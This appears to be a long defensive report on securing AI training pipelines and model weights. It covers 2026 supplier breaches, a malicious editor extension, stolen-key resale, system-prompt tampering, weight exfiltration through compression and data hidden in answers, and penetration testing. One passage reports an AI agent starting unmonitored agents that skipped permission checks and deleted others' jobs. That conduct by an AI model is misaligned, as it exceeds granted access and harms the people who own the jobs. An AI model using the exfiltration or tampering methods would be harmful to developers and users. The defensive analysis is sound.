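The second breach came on 24 October, a day after the attack on the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruder got in through the provider and ran a program on Fireworks' development machines. According to 杨, Fireworks noticed the same day and had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

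Fireworks first reported only the loss of stored keys, and had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or live traffic. On 9 November it also reported the loss of account and billing details and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials |
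| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks warns Uber, which cuts its connections to Fireworks |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a malicious extension for about 11 hours |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last activity it has seen from its attacker |
| 2 November | Fireworks gives Notion a first warning |
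| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its wider findings, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

All three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. Fireworks has linked the early October breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. When Bloomberg reported on the second breach, Fireworks had not said who carried it out. More than one attacker could also have used keys from the same theft.

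### From a training store to Cursor's internal tools

Cursor shared agent traces with Fireworks through a bucket, a container for files in cloud storage. The traces came from users who had not turned on the editor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them. According to Cursor, the attacker obtained the key that the company had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from the bucket. The key did not allow any changes to the bucket.

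A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the stolen data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials (keys that let one program use another) exposed. But the attacker needed only a few working credentials, and used them to enter online tools that Cursor relied on.

Those tools held archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, usage figures and summaries of some users' conversations with coding agents. They also held more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.

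Sharing less data could have stopped the attacker. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the attacker copied them. A rule that deleted traces after 90 days would have removed most of them, though perhaps not the ones with the useful credentials. Regularly replacing credentials would also have helped, because a password from an old trace would probably no longer have worked.

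Redacting the data before sharing it would have stopped the attack if it had caught the right credentials. Scanners miss some credentials, and how many they miss depends on both the scanner and how much data the company shares. Suppose the example company shares its 40,000 conversations with a supplier, 2% of them contain a credential, and 1 in 100 of the credentials the scanner misses opens an internal tool.

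| Conversations shared | Share of credentials removed | Credentials left | Chance that at least one opens an internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 70.8% | 234 | 90% |
| 40,000 | 96.5% | 28 | 25% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 8 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 96.5% | 3 | 3% |

Sharing a tenth of the conversations lowers the risk more than replacing a good scanner with a very good one. The company could not fine-tune well on 4,000 conversations, since its learning curve predicts an error of about 8% instead of 6%. But 4,000 may be enough for a labelling contractor or a supplier that is only running tests.

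The key Cursor issued was already fairly narrow because it was read-only. This stopped the attacker from poisoning the traces, but the attacker could still read what they contained. Cursor could have narrowed the key further by making it expire after each job or limiting it to the files the job used.

A network limit makes a key work only from approved addresses. Cursor could have restricted the key to Fireworks' machines, which would have stopped a thief who tried it from elsewhere but not someone already working from inside Fireworks, as the intruder of 24 October was. Cursor has since extended such restrictions across its suppliers where possible. A similar limit on Cursor's internal tools might have been more useful, because a credential copied from a trace would then have failed on any computer outside Cursor's network.

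### The malicious extension

Users of Cursor's editor can add extensions from a marketplace, which takes them from Open VSX, a public library of extensions, and caches copies to speed up downloads. On 29 October the attacker used another credential, this time from Cursor's internal data, to place altered copies of the Claude Code extension in the cache. The extension connects the editor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic did not publish the altered copies, and Open VSX never held them.

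Cursor's *Security notice*, from the same day, puts the exposure between about 2:27am and 1:35pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions, and the malicious code may have run on fewer computers than that. The notice named one altered version of the extension, and Cursor's later account named two.

The malicious code collected details of the computer, including the user's name, the public internet address and the names of environment variables, though not their contents. It then tried to give the attacker a way to log in:

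1. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the computer accepts for remote login.
2. It tried to turn on the computer's remote-login service.
3. It opened a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could log in, and retried about once a minute if the connection failed.

The second step needs administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows computers, so the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. Cursor also found errors in the malicious code, and the attacker's hosting company took the server offline. But the attacker's key and the background scripts stayed on a computer even after its owner uninstalled the extension. Cursor therefore gave users a script to remove both and told them to replace any credentials the computer could reach.

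According to Cursor's account, the company discovered the intruder before the extension appeared, but the account does not date the discovery. If that order is right, the attacker still had a working credential while Cursor was revoking others. A company in this position has to find every exposed credential, because the intruder needs only one that still works.

Signed releases could have stopped the attack at this last step. A publisher signs a program with a secret key, and the user's computer checks the signature before installing the program. If the editor had accepted only extensions with Anthropic's signature, it would have rejected the altered copies, because the attacker did not have Anthropic's key. A signature from the marketplace itself would have given less protection, since someone who has broken into a marketplace may be able to sign with its key too. Cursor could also have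 detected the altered copies by comparing the hashes of its cached extensions with those in Open VSX, because the hashes would not have matched.

### What the attacker controlled

The attacker controlled a software delivery channel for about 11 hours. The attack did not alter any model's weights, and Claude gave the same answers as before. Nothing in Cursor's description suggests that the malicious code changed what users sent to the model or what they got back.

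This is a borderline case of model takeover, which includes control of the system that delivers a model. The attacker decided what a program for using Claude would do on other people's computers, and tried to get remote access to those computers. With the same access to the cache, the attacker could instead have altered the extension to add hidden instructions to every request, for example to make the agent write insecure code. That would have been a clear takeover for anyone who installed the extension, again without any change to the weights.

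The attack did not compromise Cursor's own editor, which the company releases from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never reached. It also exposed no release signing keys and did not affect Cursor's production systems, live requests to models or customers' code repositories. The company found no tampering with other extensions. The separate release system probably prevented much greater harm, because an attacker with access to it and a signing key might have sent a malicious update to everyone who used the editor.

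### What Uber and Notion lost

An intruder can do a lot of harm without gaining control of anything, as the Uber breach shows. Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that the breach affected 149,346 people. The intruder took images of driving licences, along with names, postal addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Early notices covered far fewer people; Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) counted 7,870 across three states.

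The data were in a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks, according to David, and the intruder used the supplier's valid credentials. Uber's alerts never went off. An alert for failed logins or unknown accounts would not go off when a supplier's usual account reads files it is allowed to read.

Fireworks found on 6 October that its credentials had been misused. The intruder read Uber's data the next day, but Fireworks did not warn Uber until 9 October, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). An immediate warning might have let Uber cut the connection in time. Uber confirmed on 13 October that the intruder had read personal data, and had found no misuse of the data by the time of its November notice.

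A daily limit on how many records the supplier could read would have reduced the loss even without a warning. If Uber had set the limit at 5,000 people's records, the intruder could have taken at most 15,000 from 7 to 9 October, about a tenth of the actual loss. Such a limit only works if the supplier's normal jobs stay below it.

Notion lost chat transcripts from less than 1% of its workspaces. It first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, when the affected data appeared to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks, though this could not recover what someone had already copied. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data.

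The transcripts contained whatever users had typed, but not the results of tool calls, which are the documents or search results that an agent fetches during a chat. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) says Notion later reported that the breach had exposed API keys for other companies' services. As at Cursor, the keys were in text that the company had kept for analysis.

*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks' contract with Notion promised it would retain no data, but that Notion's investigation found it had kept these chats. Fireworks says that its service for running models keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both accounts could be true if Fireworks stored the chats as a dataset for Notion's classification jobs and did not count them as live traffic. Customers who rely on a promise of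 no retention therefore need to ask which services it covers.

### Reselling stolen access to models

The group that Fireworks blames for its first breach makes money from LLMjacking, the resale of stolen access to AI models at the victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on several cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled that year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). Greig reported daily charges of more than $100,000, and some organisations ran up a total of $1 million before they revoked the access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others, who resell it.

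*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) describes how two companies' keys were used after thieves took them from a supplier. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. A request to one of Anthropic's models failed, but a request to another succeeded. For several days afterwards, a program used each key to send between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the key still worked.

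Four days after the first test, the attackers tried one of the keys on model after model. A few hours later they checked how heavily they could use it, and 22 seconds after that they began sending bulk traffic. They made about 800,000 requests over the next 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The key allowed requests to data centres in many regions, so the attackers could spread the load, and rate limits blocked only about 6% of the requests.

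The small test requests gave the victim four days to notice the theft. Both keys had mostly been used from the supplier's machines, while the first test came from a home internet connection, so a rule that accepted only the supplier's addresses would have blocked that test.

A spending limit reduces the damage after a theft. The example company's customers ask about 3,300 questions a day, so it could cap its key at 10,000 requests a day. Attackers would reach the cap in under 25 minutes at the rate Read and McCarthy observed, about 27,000 requests an hour. The cap would then block customers too, until the company issued itself a new key.

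LLMjacking alone does not change how the model answers other people, but a stolen key with wider powers could let the thief take over the system. If the example company used one key both to run its model and to deploy new versions, a thief looking for cheap access could replace the model. The company should therefore use a separate key for each task.

### Changes to a live system's instructions

Changing a system prompt takes very little skill and no retraining of the model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement on X, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from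 changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

The May change to Grok is good evidence that someone can control a major chatbot's behaviour without touching its weights. It is weaker evidence about break-ins, because xAI did not name the person responsible and aimed its remedies at its own employees. In February 2025 the company had blamed an employee for an earlier instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If an employee also made the May change, it was not a model takeover as defined here, which requires an outsider. But an outsider who stole that employee's credentials could have made the same change.

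In July 2025, an outsider used a credential with excessive permissions to add malicious instructions to Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. They were instructions for deleting a user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to the public, but reported that a coding error had stopped the instructions from running. As at Cursor, the attacker used a software delivery channel, but this time the target was the AI agent's behaviour.

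A changed prompt affects far more people than a backdoor with a rare trigger. If an intruder edited the prompt so that the example company's model promised a 90-day returns period, and staff took 11 hours to notice, the model would have answered about 1,500 questions. Not all of them would concern returns, but the company might have to honour the promise to every customer who received it. Requiring a second person to approve each change would stop an intruder with one stolen account. The company could also detect changes by comparing the live prompt with the approved version every few minutes, provided the intruder could not edit both.

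An attacker can also give a model instructions without a breach, by hiding them in a web page or email that the model will read. This technique, called prompt injection, usually affects only the sessions in which the model reads that text.

### How often each route is documented

Publicly known cases are spread very unevenly across the routes in the table. The route in the first row is documented most often, and the route in the last row least often.

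| Route | What the attacker controls | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to models | Who uses the model, at the victim's expense | Several that Mandiant handled in 2026, and dozens of related breaches at AI platforms |
| Tampered software delivery | Programs that people use with a model | Cursor in 2026, Amazon in 2025, and an earlier attack on Lightning AI |
| Changed system instructions | Potentially every answer, until someone restores the prompt | Grok, twice in 2025, probably through insiders |
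| Poisoned training data or replaced weights | Chosen parts of the model's behaviour | Mostly demonstrations by researchers |

The count in the first row comes from the security firm Wiz. Read and McCarthy listed nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) added twenty related incidents by 23 November. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but the companies disclosed these incidents themselves. Some of the breaches are not known to have led to resold access, and Read and McCarthy found no single weakness linking the October breaches. One of the nine companies, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

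The second row would be longer if it included model files with hidden code, such as those JFrog found on Hugging Face. Intruders have also come close to being able to replace models that many people download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July, in which an autonomous AI agent system reached internal data and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

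The most common route thus also gives an attacker the least control over how a model behaves. This fits the criminals' motives, since they can sell stolen access within hours but would have to find a buyer for a backdoor in a shop's support model.

The order also reflects how easily victims notice each kind of attack. LLMjacking produces a large bill, and thousands of people could read Grok's strange replies on the day someone changed its prompt. A backdoor that made the example company's model approve refunds after a certain phrase might cause only a few extra refunds a month. Staff could easily assume these were ordinary mistakes.

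## Protecting stored data and model weights

The intruders at Uber and Cursor used valid credentials, so controls that only block people without credentials would not have stopped them. An organisation that trains models also has to limit what each credential can access, how long it works and how much anyone can copy with it. The first step is to find every copy of the stored data and model weights, because the organisation cannot encrypt or monitor files it has lost track of.

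### Inventory, access and storage

The example company's deletion schedule already lists most of its copies. The company's inventory adds the support archive, the host's copy of the model and the chat logs, and records where each copy is, who is responsible for it, who can read it and who can change it. Weights can end up in the wrong place as easily as data can. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some AI developers still had weights on researchers' laptops.

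The company then gives each person and program only the access its task needs.

| Person or program | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-cleaning engineer | Read and change a working copy | None |
| Labelling contractor | Read a sample of 4,000 conversations | None |
| Training job | Read the approved set | Read the base model, add new checkpoints |
| Model host | None | Read the deployed version |

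This works only if the company keeps data and weights in separate stores with separate keys. Someone who steals the host's key then gets the model and whatever it has memorised, but not the stored conversations. The training job can add checkpoints but cannot overwrite them, so an intruder who controls the job cannot replace an approved model with an altered one.

Access should also expire quickly. If a thief copies a key at a random point in its life, a 90-day key works for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour key for another 30 minutes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its weights, including hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts and the kind of network limit that Cursor now uses. Neither of these two controls stops an intruder working from an engineer's computer while the engineer is logged in.

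Another of the ten requires a second employee to approve access to weights. Suppose 20 engineers can open a developer's weights, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of an account. An attacker then has a 33% chance of getting in within a year if one account is enough, and a 6% chance if two are needed. Cutting the number of engineers to five lowers these chances to 10% and 0.4%. The real benefit of requiring a second approval is smaller, because one phishing campaign can catch two colleagues, and a busy colleague may approve an attacker's request without reading it.

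### Encryption in storage and in use

Encrypting stored files protects them if someone steals a disk or copies a backup. It does little against a stolen credential, because most storage services automatically decrypt a file for any account allowed to read it. The company should therefore keep the decryption keys in a separate system with its own access rules.

A model has to be readable while it runs, since the chip computes with the actual numbers. Confidential computing keeps those numbers inside protected memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. It works in three steps:

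1. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The model owner's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

With this arrangement, the example company's host could run the model without being able to copy it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from governments, says current chips fall short of this against the strongest attackers. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks, and an intruder might get data out by combining several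 operations that are each authorised on their own.

Software makers are already building on this technology. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a format from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular chips. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of signatures from real chips, so it provides little evidence of how secure the format would be in practice.

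### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are much larger than a model's answers, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief can copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but needs more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection could still carry about 6,000 text answers at once, if each runs at 50 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes.

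Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls every computer behind that hardware still cannot raise the limit. They would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that run only signed and tested software. To reduce traffic, an enclave could remove a model's hidden reasoning and send only the final answer.

A thief can make use of an inexact copy of a model's weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then repaired it by training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount its developers had used. The repaired model lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must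 have come from the compressed file.

| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 1.3 days |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model changed very little at 0.1 bits, but they did not test a model rebuilt from a file that small. They also compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits and repaired it with much less training. It scored 48.5% on MMLU, compared with the roughly 70% that its developers report for the original.

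Even so, a developer should base its limit on the compressed size. If the developer has a chance p of noticing the theft each day and the copying takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5% and the limit is 10 megabits a second, a thief has a 62% chance of copying the full terabyte unnoticed and a 93% chance of copying the 1.15-bit version. At 100 kilobits a second, copying the compressed version takes 133 days and the chance falls to 0.1%. But that limit allows only about 60 answers at once, far too few for a popular service.

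A developer with many customers therefore has to inspect outgoing data as well as limit it. A thief then has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to fake accounts. If the thief has 10,000 such accounts, each receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of what they receive can carry hidden data, stealing the 144-gigabyte file would take about 13 years. If each account also received a one-megabyte image every day, it would take less than five months, so weights are much easier to steal from a service that sends images or video.

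*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data. A model chooses its words by a known process, and hiding data in those words requires departing from it. Brown and colleagues preferred another defence, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. The mark takes few resources and is fairly hard to remove, but it helps only after the theft.

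None of this helps the example company much, because at 10 megabits a second an attacker could copy out its 80-megabyte adapter in 64 seconds and its 72 megabytes of training text in 58. The company gets more protection from restricting where data can go, for example by blocking its training store from sending anything except to the training machines. It can also limit how many conversations the contractor's account can read each day.

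### Logs and source records

A useful access log records who opened or changed which file, from where, and how much they copied. The company should send it to a system that the store's administrators cannot edit, since an intruder who gains administrator access will want to delete it. The company also needs to notice when logging stops. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on an Anthropic report, describes a setting that switched off filters against biological weapons for human-feedback contractors. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught, and nobody noticed for eleven months.

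Logging conflicts with minimisation when logs contain what people typed. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. It says that comparing many requests over time was the only way it caught several attackers who were using stolen customer keys. As a compromise, the example company could keep the list of who opened which file for a year and the text of new chats for 30 days.

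The company's source records already list the account each conversation came from and everyone who changed it. For each model, the company adds the exact base model, dataset and training code, and the person who started the training. If staff find poisoned conversations six months later, they can use these records to identify which checkpoints the company trained on them.

### How hashes and signatures detect a change

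SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint as the first.

The example company computes the hash of its checkpoint when training ends. Before each load, the host's software computes the hash again and blocks the file if the two differ. This would catch an edit as small as the one about Yuri Gagarin and the Moon. For the dataset, the company hashes each conversation and then hashes the list of results. If the final hash changes, the company can compare the old and new lists to find which conversations were added, removed or altered.

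An altered file will pass this check if the intruder can also change the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents that. The company signs the hash with a secret key that it keeps on a separate device, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can read the public key but cannot use it to sign an altered file.

The company has to sign the version number along with the hash, and the host must accept only the current version. Otherwise an intruder could restore an old model with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The host also has to load the same bytes it checked, because the file could change between checking and loading. Converting the weights to a lower precision changes the hash, so the company has to test and sign the converted file separately. The system prompt needs its own signature.

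Neither method helps if the data were bad when the company signed them. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the training set contained 60 poisoned conversations when it was signed, it will still pass every later check. A valid signature on the base model shows that the file came from the supplier, but not what the supplier trained it on. The company should sign only after it has tested the data or the model, and record which tests it ran.

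Signature methods also become outdated. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several methods, including some that software makers widely use for signing. It did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them. An executive order from June sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures on important systems to quantum-resistant methods.

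A forged signature works only while some machine still accepts the old signing method, so the example company can protect itself by replacing that method and signing its files again. Replacing an encryption method doesn't protect conversations a thief has already copied, because the thief can read them once someone breaks the old method. The company therefore gains from deleting conversations long before that happens.

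### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, grades defences for model weights by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
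| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An attacker needs only one of them to work, so a developer with excellent encryption and an unguarded server room may have a low security level overall. The levels are expert estimates, and nobody has tested them against a multi-year attack by 1,000 government hackers.

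### Where leading developers stand

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

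The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic does not claim to stop governments. In its August report, the company limits its main security standard to attacks by criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of software flaws, whom the company says no leading developer can stop. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it rents computing from more providers, whose security varies, and because making distillation harder makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

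Outsiders have verified little of this in public. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, but that system does not guard the weights. In September, three people from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). It is a bad sign that so few people could break into a company that wants to keep governments out, though getting into its systems is still some way short of copying its weights.

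No developer is known to have reached level 5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings that block radio signals and chips with better protection. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national programme with the same goal.

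The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a capable attacker, and whether encrypted links between distant sites would withstand an attack by a government.

### Insiders and suppliers

An insider already has some of the access that an outsider would have to steal. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those nearer the weights. It would also bar anyone from entering the most sensitive areas alone. Two-person approval also helps against insiders, but a dishonest engineer can still misuse the access the job requires.

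Knowledge is harder to protect than files, because encryption and traffic limits would not stop a departing researcher from remembering how a model works. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen, and it lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak.

AI agents can act as insiders as well. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so staff discovered them only through the damage. An agent therefore needs its own credentials with narrow permissions, separate from those of the employee who starts it.

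Suppliers' staff may be the least visible people with access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip revealed the breach. Anthropic closed the gap the same day and found that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data. It also admitted that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

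The example company could make the same mistake if it treated its labelling contractor only as a purchase and overlooked that the contractor's staff have access. Its contract should require the contractor to vet its staff, give each of them a separate account, and pass the same duties on to its own suppliers.

### What the law requires

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers, and suppliers that process data for them, to provide security "appropriate to the risk". They may take cost and the state of the art into account. The article lists pseudonymisation, encryption, the ability to restore data, and regular testing, but makes none of them compulsory in every case. Because the example company treats its weights as personal data, it has to protect them to the same standard.

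The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on the type of system. Once it applies, Article 15 will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist data poisoning and other tampering. Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A support model like the example company's falls under neither article.

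The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55. Developers who sign it must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. That is close to RAND's level 3. They must also keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, use encryption, run background checks and arrange independent security reviews. These requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

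California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of security.

In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking the data's origins in a signed record that nobody can rewrite, checking hashes, signing approved changes with quantum-resistant methods, encrypting data and deleting it securely. The guidance is not binding, but a regulator could use it as evidence of what counts as appropriate under Article 32. EN 304 223, a newer standard from the European body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general.

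### Security and research speed

Most of these controls are cheap and quick. Software can check a signature in minutes, and approving a colleague's request takes even less time. A company of any size can afford an inventory, short-lived keys and separate stores, and the example company needs little more.

Isolation is far more burdensome. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stopping state attackers would require developers to disconnect systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what staff can see. All of this would slow research. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several distant sites constantly exchange updates between them. They might have to send those updates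 by courier once a day instead, or stop training across sites.

Suppose isolation slows a developer's research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months a year, and the theft of its unreleased model would give a rival a ten-month advance. Measured only in time, isolation is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 12 percentage points. Counting the harm a thief could do with the model lowers that threshold. However, the developer bears all of the delay and only part of the harm, and it may fall behind a competitor that skips the precautions, so it will probably choose less security than the public would want.

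Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concludes that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND warns in a report on governing AI security that overly strict rules could limit innovation and shut out small firms. A rule tied to a model's abilities, like the one in the European code, largely avoids shutting out small firms, because few of them train models that exceed the best free ones. It could still limit innovation, since the developers it covers do the most advanced research.

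The task force's plan is meant to let developers postpone the choice. They would prepare the buildings and chips now and accept the slowdown only when a model justified it. They would have to recognise such a model at least six months before they finished training it. A developer that recognised it too late would have its most valuable weights in storage while it was still installing the protection.

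## Penetration testing a training pipeline

The example company has separate stores, short-lived keys and signed checkpoints, but it does not know whether these would stop a thief. It can find out with a penetration test, in which authorised people or software try what a thief would try, within agreed limits, and report how far they got.

Companies sometimes buy a different check that is sold as a penetration test. Suppose an engineer has mistakenly given the labelling contractor's key permission to read the raw export. A vulnerability scan, which compares a company's systems with a list of known flaws, would probably miss the mistake because the software is up to date. An auditor, who compares the company's controls with a written standard, would notice it only by checking the key's actual permissions as well as the policy. Red teamers who test a model's answers try to make it produce something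 it should not, such as a memorised address, and don't test the storage. A penetration tester would use the key to open the export and show the company what a thief could take.

"Red team" also has an older meaning in computer security, where it refers to a long, mostly secret exercise that tests the defenders' reactions as well as their systems. Two such exercises by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

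### Standards for testers

SP 800-115, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery whenever new access reveals more systems. The guide dates from 2008, so it does not cover poisoned training data or stolen model weights.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide, whose first full version appeared in November 2025, fills part of that gap. It groups its tests under the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. The infrastructure tests cover attacks such as poisoned fine-tuning and theft of a model during development. One data test checks whether an organisation holds more personal data than it needs. Many of the other tests examine a model's answers, so running the whole guide involves more than a penetration test.

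MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that criminals have used or researchers have demonstrated against AI systems, with names such as "Poison Training Data" and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". Testers can use it to choose their attacks, and the shared names make reports from different firms easier to compare. MITRE revises the catalogue often, so a test report should state which version the testers used.

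### From permission to retest

Someone with the power to permit the test has to sign an authorisation before it begins. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries (in Britain, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990), and good intentions may not be a defence. The example company can authorise attacks on its own accounts and stores, but it needs written agreement from its host to test the host's machines and from the contractor to test the contractor's laptops. Any machines not covered by an agreement have to be left out of the test.

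The rules of engagement, as NIST calls the document, list the systems and accounts in scope, the test dates, the forbidden methods, what to do on finding real personal data, and who can stop the test at any hour. NIST's guide includes a template. Only two or three people at the company should know the dates, or the test will not show whether staff notice an ordinary attack. One of them has to be reachable day and night, in case a colleague mistakes the tester for a real intruder and is about to shut down operations.

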